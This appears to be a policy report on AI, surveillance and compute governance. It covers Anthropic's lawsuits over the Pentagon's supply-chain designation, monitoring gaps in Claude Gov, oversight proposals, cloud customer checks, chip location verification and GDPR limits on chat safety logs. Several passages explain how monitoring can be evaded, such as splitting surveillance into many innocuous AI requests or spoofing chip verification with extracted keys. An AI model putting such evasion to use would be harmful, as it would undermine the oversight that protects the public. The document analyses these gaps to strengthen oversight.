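In 2010, Congress created the supply chain designation power to address a different problem, the risk that an adversary might sabotage or spy on military computer systems through their components. Lin found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum written after the first two announcements. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." According to news reports Lin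 cites, the NSA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April.

Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it sued in both because Hegseth had made two designations under separate statutes.

| | Federal court in Northern California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law in question | A 2010 power over national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
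| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |
| Is Claude a risk? | No evidence that Anthropic could or would sabotage it | Its restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticism | Claim rejected |

Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, but she objected to the wider punishment, which she thought came from a desire "to make a public example out of Anthropic". In the Washington case, the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion about risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two judges had emphasized AI's unpredictability at the hearing in May, and that one called it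 "a fundamental black box".

That reasoning would apply to every large model, because all of them are black boxes. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors, which left only the government's distrust of Anthropic. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Karen Henderson's view, in dissent, that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic had written its restrictions into the contract rather than hiding them as a saboteur would.

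On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, although Lin has set aside the other exclusion.

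The Pentagon has meanwhile replaced Claude. It had used the model to analyse intelligence through a system called Maven, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish version of a BBC report. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, reports that the Pentagon missed its end-of-August target for removing Claude because the model was built into so many systems. 정 also reports that the Pentagon has expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

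### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The terms it published let the department use its models for "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused, but bar anyone from "intentionally" using them for domestic surveillance of Americans. After criticism, OpenAI extended this restriction to commercially acquired personal data.

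On paper, OpenAI therefore obtained much of what the Pentagon had denied Anthropic. But the word "intentionally" may matter, because an agency that buys a file to look for foreign agents, and profiles thousands of Americans in the process, could say it never intended to watch them.

The Windows on Theory post treats enforcement as more important than wording. OpenAI keeps control of its own safeguards and can place its engineers with the department. It does not currently serve the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, and it promised to announce any change. The post also argues that a safeguard against *mass* surveillance need not catch every misuse, because a project that covers millions of people gives the safeguard millions of chances to detect it.

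Amodei dismissed the safeguards in a rival's deal as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff on the day his own deal collapsed, so he may not have been impartial. A better objection comes from the OpenAI employee's own post. If the tax authority replaced its staff with AI, its leaders could order audits of their political enemies. Each agent would see only one taxpayer's file and an ordinary instruction, so it could not tell why someone had chosen that taxpayer. Surveillance split into 10,000 requests would look like ordinary investigations unless somebody compared the requests with each other, as providers do when they look for slow-moving cyberattacks.

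### Whether a supplier should set the limits

The government argues that elected authorities should decide how the military uses its tools, because voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic. On this view, a company that blocks surveillance this year might block help for an ally the next, and officers cannot plan operations that depend on a supplier's moral approval. One official said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company for permission to make an exception. Anthropic seems to have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack would be unlikely to see it that way.

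Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

The argument has force if only a few companies make the best models, because an agreement among three or four of them could override national policy. The concentration argument applies to companies as well as governments. A company's promises are also easier to change than a statute. Anthropic, for example, loosened its wording on who may read customers' retained chats within months of publishing it.

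But Anthropic had no veto, because other suppliers were available and it offered to help the Pentagon switch to one. The democratic argument also supports limits set by Congress better than limits set by one department. Congress has not forbidden the military to build profiles of Americans from bought data, but it has never voted to allow it either. When officials decide for themselves, in secret, what the lack of a ban permits, voters have little more control over them than over Anthropic.

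The threat of punishment weakens the argument further. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A company that expects to lose billions of dollars for refusing a demand will probably comply, and the public will then never learn that the demand was made.

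### Who can see the government's prompts

Anthropic could not have known whether the Pentagon had broken the company's ban on mass surveillance. This weakness in the ban received less attention than the lawsuits.

| | Public versions of Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | Detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene | Record a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene |
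| Can Anthropic see the scores? | Yes | No |
| Can Anthropic read the prompts? | Yes, under its access rules | No |
| How Anthropic enforces its rules | Blocked replies, warnings and bans | Through the contract only |

A classifier may therefore flag a student's question to Claude about nerve agents for human review, but Anthropic would not find out if an official asked Claude Gov for profiles of 10,000 protesters. Only a clause that Anthropic wrote into the contract would restrict the official.

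Some of this difference is justified. Prompts on classified systems can contain military plans and the names of spies, and a company that could read them would be a target for foreign intelligence services. Anthropic's lack of access also helped it in court. The Pentagon had warned of hidden "backdoors" in its memorandum, but Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not read, alter or switch off a model once the department had it.

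The department can therefore justify keeping its use of AI secret from the supplier, but not from everyone outside the department. That wider secrecy creates the imbalance at the centre of the concentration argument. Monitoring by AI companies currently makes the imbalance worse, because it could flag a private company that used Claude to profile protesters but exempts the customer with the most power over other people.

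### Who could check the government's use

An inspector general, who investigates waste and abuse inside a department, is best placed to start. Inspectors general can have security clearance, so they could read what Anthropic cannot. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for every prompt. If other suppliers' models do the same, an inspector could begin with the highest scores, then look for large numbers of similar requests about Americans to find surveillance that was split into small pieces.

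The weakness is that the president can remove an inspector general, who may therefore not want to find a programme that the president ordered. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring the department to send the same figures to the congressional intelligence committees, which include members of the opposition party.

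Courts are more independent, but they can usually act only when somebody sues. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their own communications. People profiled from purchased data have the same difficulty, since nobody tells them they have been profiled.

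A court that supervises a programme regularly can do better. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the government's rules for searching communications collected from foreigners abroad, which include many Americans' messages. One of its opinions, made public in 2023, showed that the FBI had misused the database more than 278,000 times, including to search for protesters, crime victims and 19,000 donors to a political campaign. Investigators could count the abuses only where the system had recorded each search, which is good evidence that audits work. But the FBI had made most of those searches before anyone stopped it. The court does not review data that agencies buy.

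Congress could close that gap by requiring agencies to get a warrant to buy data that they would need a warrant to demand. The House passed such a bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, in April 2024, but the Senate did not. The bill would protect everyone whichever AI model an agency used, which a contract with a single supplier cannot do. European legislators have left a similar gap in their AI law, which excludes defence entirely (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

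A narrower rule could target the combining of data. Congress could require agencies to register any AI project that builds profiles of more than, say, 1,000 Americans, and to state its purpose and data sources. Smaller investigations would be unaffected. The threshold would need to count people across related projects, so that officials couldn't avoid registration by splitting a large project into smaller ones. Agencies could publish the number of projects and people profiled each year without revealing whom they were investigating.

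The Windows on Theory post proposes that AI companies measure and report the risk of mass surveillance, as they already do for biological weapons, and at least publish their process when the details are classified. A developer could test, for example, whether its model will build profiles of protesters when the instructions call them suspects. Because these tests would take place before the government receives the model, an inspector would still need access to the prompts to see what officials later asked it to do.

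## Cloud customer checks and chip tracking: monitoring computing power instead of conversations

Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips in a small number of data centres. Governments can therefore watch the chips and the companies that rent them without reading anyone's conversations. Supporters hope this could replace much of the monitoring of ordinary users. It could help detect chip smuggling and the secret training of very large models, but misusing a finished model takes so little computing power that these checks would usually miss it.

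| Proposal | What it collects | About whom | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Names, contact details, payment details and internet addresses | Every customer, with extra checks on foreign ones | False identities; foreign customers who train large models |
| Location checks on exported chips | Each chip's identity and how quickly it replies to a signal | Owners of advanced chips, mostly companies | Chips that are not where they should be |
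| Hardware proofs about training | Digital fingerprints of models during training | Developers with many chips | Training that breaks an agreed rule |

### Identity checks on cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies should have to find out who their customers are, much as banks do. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), was aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers and move to new ones before investigators can trace them. It also covered foreign customers who train AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A cloud company would have to:

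1. Collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses.
2. Collect the same details for anyone who controls a customer company or owns at least 25% of it.
3. Verify the identities of foreign customers and owners, and have a procedure for those it cannot verify, such as refusing them an account.
4. Keep its verification records for two years after the customer closes the account or last uses it.
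5. Report any foreign customer who trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

The company would not have to read customers' files. Its report on a training run would identify the customer and state that the run had taken place.

The proposal would still have affected many people. The Bureau estimated that it would apply to between 25 and 1,837 companies, but those companies would have had to collect details from all their customers to identify the foreign ones. The proposal also covered services that have little to do with AI, including proxy services, which hide a user's internet address. A foreign dissident who rented an American server to get around censorship would have had to prove their identity, and American investigators could later have demanded the record. The dual-use argument therefore applies even to a customer register that contains no conversations.

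A cloud company can often recognise a large training run from the outside, because thousands of connected chips work at nearly full capacity for weeks. It is harder to tell whether the customer is training a language model or simulating the climate. Under the proposal, a company would count as knowing about a reportable run if it was aware of a high probability of one or deliberately avoided finding out. A cautious company might therefore examine its customers' work more closely than the rule required, or report doubtful cases.

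Some commenters on an earlier version predicted that skilled hackers would evade the checks. A hacker could divide the work among several providers or use a stolen American identity, since the company would have to verify only foreign customers. Honest small companies would probably find the paperwork hardest. The trade group i2Coalition told the department in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members were small or medium-sized businesses.

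The proposal rested on two presidential orders. One, from 2021, covers identity checks. The other covered the reports on AI training, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the White House. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as not yet enacted, based on a March 2025 copy.

### A narrower rule for large customers

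The government has since restricted cloud computing in another way. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore legally rent the same chip in another country. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this gap. The rule took effect on 19 November.

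Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them.

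This rule is much less intrusive than the 2024 proposal. A data centre has to know who ultimately owns its large customers, but it has no reason to collect a student's telephone number. But if the Bureau adds together the use of many small Chinese customers, data centres may have to ask every customer where they are based to make sure the total stays below the limit.

### How a signal can locate a chip

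Export controls also fail when smugglers move the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check where exported chips are. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. In mid-November the bill was one of three chip bills the Senate might add to its annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

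The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would have let companies choose among methods such as inspections, certificates from American operators and checks based on signal delay. An August version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have required new exports to have a location-verification mechanism within a year of the bill becoming law.

A check by signal delay works like this:

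1. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server uses the signature to confirm which chip replied, and measures how long the reply took.
4. The server converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. Because the signal has to go there and back, a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 100 × *t* km away. If a server in Singapore receives a reply from the chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 km. The nearest part of mainland China is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip is not there. It could be in Malaysia or Indonesia, though, and the reply time would not show which.

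The owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but cannot easily make it seem closer. A radio link could be faster than fibre, because radio waves travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond. That would raise the maximum distance in this example to 1,500 km, which still rules out China.

Cables rarely follow a straight line and network equipment adds delays, so a chip 300 km away might take 8 milliseconds to reply, which would prove only that it was within 800 km. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, since congestion can only slow the signal down. A second server can narrow the area further. If two servers 1,500 km apart both get a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 km of each. The area that meets both conditions is about 450,000 square kilometres, a seventh of what one server could establish alone.

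Nearby locations are much harder to rule out. Taiwan is only about 130 km from mainland China at the strait's narrowest point. A server on that part of the coast would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out the mainland, and ordinary network delays could use up most of that time.

### What location checks miss

Developers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the method would be affordable and give investigators useful leads, but has significant shortcomings.

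A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, switched off or behind a company's firewall. An inspector then has to visit, which is why CSET recommends combining signals with physical inspections. A smuggler who extracts a chip's secret key could also have another machine answer from the approved country. And a chip can stay where it should be while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. The November rule addresses such rentals only by requiring someone to check the customer.

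The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says the method protects privacy "without enabling government surveillance". That is true of the signal, which reveals a chip's identity and rough location but nothing about the work it is doing. The register used for the check is more sensitive. CSET wants a single organisation to know the intended location of every chip, even after the chip changes owner, so that organisation would know who owns most of the world's advanced computing power. CSET proposes that an independent, government-certified body run the servers, which would reduce the risk of concentrating this information with the government or a chip maker.

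### Nvidia's objections

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (August 2025), Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, rejected tracking and remote shut-off functions in chips. He argued that hackers would eventually find any secret way into a chip, putting hospitals, banks and power companies at risk. He cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. It gave officials a way to read people's messages, and researchers soon found flaws in it.

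Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American politicians' calls for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoors, but foreign customers have a reason to avoid a chip that the US government can trace or disable.

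The security argument is much stronger against a shut-off switch than against a location check. Whoever controls the switch could use it against a smuggler, but also against an ally during a trade dispute or a company that had offended the president. If one secret key could disable a million chips, anyone who stole it could disable them all. A location check that only requires the chip to sign a random number gives an attacker far less to exploit, although any extra code could contain a mistake that lets someone in. Congress could require location checks and forbid remote shut-off in the same law.

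A trade group that includes Nvidia also argued in March 2026 that the checks may not work, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

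Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. Customers run it themselves, which gives Nvidia and the government less access to their systems but may make the tool easier for a dishonest customer to manipulate than one run by an independent body.

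### Proving facts about a training run

A location check cannot show whether a developer is training a dangerous model on legally owned chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out without giving inspectors the model or its data.

1. At random moments, each chip records a digital fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory.
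2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips.
4. The developer has to account for each fingerprint. Computers that both sides trust repeat short stretches of the recorded training and check that they produce the same model.
5. The same computers test whether the run followed the rules, for example by staying below an agreed size, and tell the inspectors only the result.

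Inspectors could find a large secret run by examining a small share of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and a developer secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%. If inspectors choose 300 at random, the chance that they miss every chip in the run is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the developer uses only 1,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 to have the same chance of success. These figures hold only if every chip in the secret run has recorded a usable fingerprint.

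The method depends on a complete register, because inspectors cannot sample chips they do not know about. Rounding can also make two computers get slightly different results when they repeat the same training, so the check has to allow small differences without letting anyone pass off a false record.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, proposes hardware that could also enforce the rules. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit beside each AI chip and monitor its work, and a sealed case would protect both from tampering. The processor could confirm that a run had stayed within an agreed limit, or stop the run at that limit. It would keep the developer's data inside the case, and anyone could inspect its design and software.

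This could let rival countries check each other's compliance without sharing secrets. But the designers want the rules to be updatable, and a processor that can stop a dangerous training run could also stop a political opponent from training a model. Publishing the software would show users the current rules but wouldn't prevent a government from imposing new ones. Requiring several countries to approve each update would offer better protection, but it might delay fixes for security flaws. Engineers would still have to build and test both papers' designs at full scale.

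### Why thresholds go out of date

Rules about training need a way to determine which runs are large enough to cover. The presidential order that Trump revoked used 10^26 calculations as its main reporting threshold, and California's Senate Bill 53 uses the same number to define the most advanced models. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 calculations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would reach 10^26 in about 290 days.

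According to Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, including some that were more capable than any earlier model. A government that relied on a 10^26 threshold would therefore have missed some of the models it most wanted to know about. Outsiders have also usually overestimated how much computing power Anthropic's models needed, according to the paper.

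Lowering the threshold would help for a while. Suppose better methods make training three times as efficient each year. After two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 calculations using a ninth as many, so about 1,100 chips could do what had taken 10,000. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover equally capable models, and each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under supervision.

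Anthropic still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Regulators could therefore use a developer's computing power to decide which developers to examine, then test their models' abilities directly. A company with 100,000 advanced chips deserves attention even if each of its training runs falls below the threshold.

### Why misuse stays out of sight

Using a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Suppose someone plans a crime with a model that uses 50 billion of its parameters to write each token, or piece of a word. Each token takes about two calculations per parameter, or 100 billion in total. A thousand answers of 500 tokens each would take 5 × 10^16 calculations, one two-billionth of the 10^26 threshold. A single H100 could do that in about two minutes.

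A criminal who rents chips to run an open-weight model may also go unnoticed. Even the large Kimi K3 model fits on 18 H100s, far below the November rule's threshold of about 760. Running a smaller model on a laptop involves no cloud company.

Someone who uses a commercial chatbot is even harder to find this way, because the model answers thousands of people on the same chips. If OpenAI rents those chips, OpenAI is the data centre's customer, and the data centre's owner may never learn who the users are. OpenAI's classifiers flagged the Tumbler Ridge killer's account in 2025 based on the text of her chats. A check on cloud customers would have identified only OpenAI, and a location check would have confirmed only that its chips were in the right place.

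## How GDPR's data-minimisation rules apply to chat safety logs

The GDPR lets a company keep a safety log of private chats if it can justify each kind of data in the log and how long it keeps that data. Suppose a company in Dublin runs a chatbot with 10 million European users. It copies every chat into a safety log and deletes the copy after 30 days, even if the user deletes the original sooner. If a safety classifier flags a chat, the company keeps it for two years. The 30-day log would probably be lawful if the company had good evidence to justify it. Keeping every flagged chat for two years probably would not be, and the rules on sensitive data are unclear enough that either practice might be unlawful.

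### Who is responsible for the log

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. A processor only handles data on a controller's behalf. The Dublin company is the controller of its consumers' chats because it chose to create the log and decided what to use it for.

Business customers complicate this. If a law firm buys access to a chatbot, the firm is normally the controller of its lawyers' prompts, and the company that provides the chatbot is its processor. OpenAI's Europe privacy policy follows this division and leaves content processed for business customers to OpenAI's agreements with them. But under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor that decides the purposes of processing itself counts as a controller for that processing. If the company keeps a log to catch attackers among its own customers, it is serving its own purpose and could hardly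 claim to be following the law firm's instructions. It is less clear whether the firm and the company would then be joint controllers, who must agree which of them answers users' requests.

### A purpose narrow enough to check

The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* explains that a company may collect data only for a specific purpose, and must tell people what that purpose is. "To keep people safe" would be too vague, because it could justify keeping almost anything. "To detect cyberattacks, weapons development, child abuse, threats of violence and stolen accounts" would probably be specific enough, since an outsider could check whether a particular record helps with any of these.

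The company may later use the log for another purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Training the safety classifier on chats it wrongly flagged would probably be compatible because it is closely related to detecting misuse, but using the log to choose advertisements would not be.

The company must also control copies. In *Digi* (2022), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered the case of a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customers' data into a test database to fix a fault. Digi forgot to delete the copy, and a hacker found it about 18 months later. The Court accepted that fixing the fault could be compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, but ruled that Digi could not keep the copy after finishing the work. An engineer who copied a week of chats to repair the Dublin company's classifier would likewise have to delete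 them once the repair was finished.

### The three-step legitimate-interests test

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis. Consent would not work for a safety log because an attacker could refuse it. The company also cannot rely on a legal obligation, since no general EU law requires it to log chats. That leaves legitimate interests, the basis companies use for most of their security work.

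The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, described the test in Opinion 28/2024. The opinion is about AI models rather than safety logs, but the test is the same. According to the EDPB (2024), a company must:

1. Identify a legitimate interest, its own or someone else's.
2. Show that using the data is necessary for that interest.
3. Show that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it.

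The log easily meets the first step. The opinion gives detecting fraudulent behaviour and improving the detection of threats to a computer system as examples of legitimate interests. The interest must also be real and present rather than speculative, and a company can show that it is if it has already caught attackers on its service.

Helping the police is a weaker interest. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court ruled that a private company such as Meta cannot, in principle, rely on a legitimate interest in sharing information with the police to prevent and prosecute crime, because that aim is unrelated to its business. Under the GDPR's introductory recitals, however, a company may report possible crimes or threats to public security in individual cases. The Dublin company could therefore probably report a threat it occasionally found in a log kept to protect its service,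 but a log built to supply the police with evidence would need a law authorising it. When someone's life is in danger, the company can also rely on a separate legal basis, the protection of vital interests.

The third step depends partly on what users reasonably expect. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) argues that people generally do not expect companies to train models on their data, which counts against the company. Users are more likely to expect checks for abuse, particularly if the company told them at sign-up. But few would expect a chat to remain in a log for weeks after they delete it. A company could correct that expectation more effectively with a sentence beside the delete button than with a paragraph deep in a privacy policy.

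Regulators also consider how the log affects people, as Velli (2024) notes in a commentary on the opinion. Ten million people may have confided illnesses, debts and affairs, and nearly all of them are innocent. Strict limits on human review help the company justify the log, because a chat examined only by software intrudes less on privacy than one read by a stranger. The GDPR also gives particular weight to children's interests, so a chatbot popular with teenagers would need stronger safeguards.

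### Whether the company needs 30 days

The company has to show that it could not protect its service about as well with less data. Under the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies. Asserting that attacks are often slow would not be enough.

Suppose that, in a trial, the company kept short labels on requests for 90 days and used them to work out how many days of records it would have needed to detect each of last year's 200 slow attacks.

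| Length of record (all numbers invented) | Attacks detected | Extra attacks detected per added day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 150 | – |
| 14 days | 184 | 4.9 |
| 30 days | 198 | 0.9 |
| 90 days | 200 | 0.03 |

A 90-day log would almost certainly fail the data-minimisation test, because it triples the number of stored chats to catch two more attackers. The choice between 14 and 30 days depends on what the other 14 attackers were doing. Keeping chats for 30 days looks proportionate if they were breaking into hospitals, but not if they were sending spam.

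Data minimisation applies to what the log contains as well as how long it is kept. Detecting a slow attack requires an account number, a time and some record of the request, so copying the user's date of birth, payment history or list of contacts into the log would fail the minimisation test. The company should also test whether it could delete the text after 14 days and keep only labels until day 30. If that caught nearly all of the 198 attackers, a regulator could reasonably ask why the company stores everyone's text for two more weeks.

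The leading judgment on excessive storage is *Schrems v Meta* (case C-446/21), from October 2024. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, sued after receiving Facebook advertisements aimed at gay people. The Court ruled that data minimisation forbids a social network from using all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without a time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. It left national courts to decide how long a period is acceptable.

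Preventing attacks is a much weightier purpose than selling advertisements, so the judgment does not mean that a 30-day safety log is too long. But it rules out the argument that more data is always useful and therefore always necessary. The Dublin company would be in a stronger position if it kept different kinds of chat for different periods, such as 30 days for programming requests and two days for recipe requests. The classifier would have to sort them reliably, even when attackers tried to disguise programming requests as recipe requests.

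### Two years for flagged chats

Under storage limitation, a flag alone is a poor reason to keep a chat for two years, because most flags are mistakes.

If the classifier flags 10,000 chats a month and reviewers confirm 500 of them, the two-year store will eventually hold 240,000 chats, 228,000 of which broke no rule. If the company let dismissed chats expire with the rest of the 30-day log, the store would hold only 12,000. Keeping the dismissed chats would probably fail the test unless the company could show why it needed them. It might want some as examples of innocent text to train its classifier, but a small sample without names would usually be enough.

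Keeping logs for two years is easier to justify for confirmed violations. The company may need evidence if the user appeals or sues, and it may need to recognise the same attacker on a new account. But to keep a banned user out, it needs an email address or a payment-card fingerprint more than the full conversation. It could delete the text once the appeal period has ended and keep the identifier for longer.

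The real policies are open to similar objections. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and Anthropic would struggle to prove this for classifier scores it keeps years longer than the flagged text. OpenAI gives no fixed limit on how long it keeps banned users' data. When a company cannot state a retention period, the GDPR allows it to publish the criteria it uses to set one, and OpenAI lists several, including how sensitive the information is and how much harm a leak could do. That may satisfy the duty to inform users, but OpenAI still has to delete the data eventually, and *Schrems v Meta* makes indefinite retention harder to defend.

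### Chats about health, politics and crime

Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids companies from processing data that reveal someone's health, sex life, religion, political opinions or ethnic origin. A company can process such data if, for example, the user explicitly consents or a law permits it for a substantial public interest, but legitimate interests are not an exception. No exception clearly covers a private company's general safety log.

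The Court has interpreted "sensitive" broadly. It decided in 2022 that the name of someone's partner counts if it indirectly reveals their sexual orientation. In the *Bundeskartellamt* case it added that when a company collects sensitive and other data together as one set, a single sensitive item is enough for the prohibition to apply. On a strict reading, one user's question about chemotherapy would make the entire log unlawful unless an exception applied.

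The company's best defence is that it is not looking for this information. In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), the Court accepted that a search engine cannot check every web page for sensitive data in advance. It applied the prohibition only within the limits of the search engine's responsibilities and capabilities, mainly after someone asks it to remove a link. A Cologne appeals court used similar reasoning in May 2025 when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on users' public posts. But a chatbot company chose to store these messages and has software that can recognise their subjects, so it may struggle to argue that it could not have identified the sensitive ones.

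The company could reduce the risk by having the classifier discard harmless chats about health within hours. But it would have to search, if only briefly, for the information that Article 9 protects. Whether Article 9 would permit this is unsettled, and a law that allowed such screening under strict conditions would be better than leaving each company to guess.

Article 10 also bars private companies from processing data about criminal convictions and offences unless EU or national law authorises it. A log entry marked "possible fraud" might fall under this rule, but it is unclear how strong a suspicion must be to count. National laws also differ. Dutch law, for instance, allows a company to process data about offences that someone has committed, or is expected to commit, against the company or its staff. That would cover a user who attacks the chatbot's own servers but not the far more dangerous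 case of a user who plans to poison a neighbour.

### The impact assessment

A company must assess the risks before it starts any processing that is likely to endanger people's rights. The Dublin company would have to do this because it monitors millions of people and handles sensitive data on a large scale. The assessment must describe the log, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to users and set out how the company will reduce them.

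The company would pass this step if its assessment contained evidence like the trial results above, and fail if it wrote the assessment after launch to justify a period it had already chosen. If a high risk remained despite the safeguards, it would have to consult the regulator before starting. The GDPR does not require companies to publish these assessments, but publishing a summary would let outsiders challenge the reasoning without revealing to attackers which phrases trigger a flag.

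### What users can demand

Users have a right to a copy of their data, which would include the classifier's score as well as the chats. The company can withhold some material to protect other people's privacy or its trade secrets, but it cannot refuse the whole request on those grounds. It is less clear whether the company may hide a flag from someone it is investigating. The GDPR lets governments restrict access to protect criminal investigations, but only through legislation, which varies by country.

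Users can also object when a company relies on legitimate interests to process their data. The company must then stop unless it can show "compelling legitimate grounds" that override the user's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. It could not let everyone opt out, because attackers would do so. But each objection depends on the user's own situation. A woman who has used the chatbot to plan her escape from a violent husband might have good reason to fear a leak, and if nothing in her chats suggests misuse, the company would have little reason to refuse.

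The right to erasure leads to similar results. Deleting a chat shows that the user no longer wants it in their history, but the company may keep its safety copy for as long as it has a valid reason. It usually no longer has one after reviewers dismiss a flag. To comply, the company must be able to find and delete one person's chats in the log.

A user who gets no satisfactory answer can complain to a regulator or go to court. If the company bans the user without meaningful human involvement, Article 22 on solely automated decisions may apply.

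### Pseudonyms and customer-held logs

The company would be pseudonymising the log if it replaced account names with random codes and kept the list of codes in a separate system. The Court explained the effect of pseudonymisation in *EDPS v SRB* (case C-413/23 P), decided in September 2025.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from people who lost money when a Spanish bank collapsed. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the list of names. The Court ruled that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people they relate to. But the comments remained personal data for the SRB, which should have told people in advance that it would share their comments.

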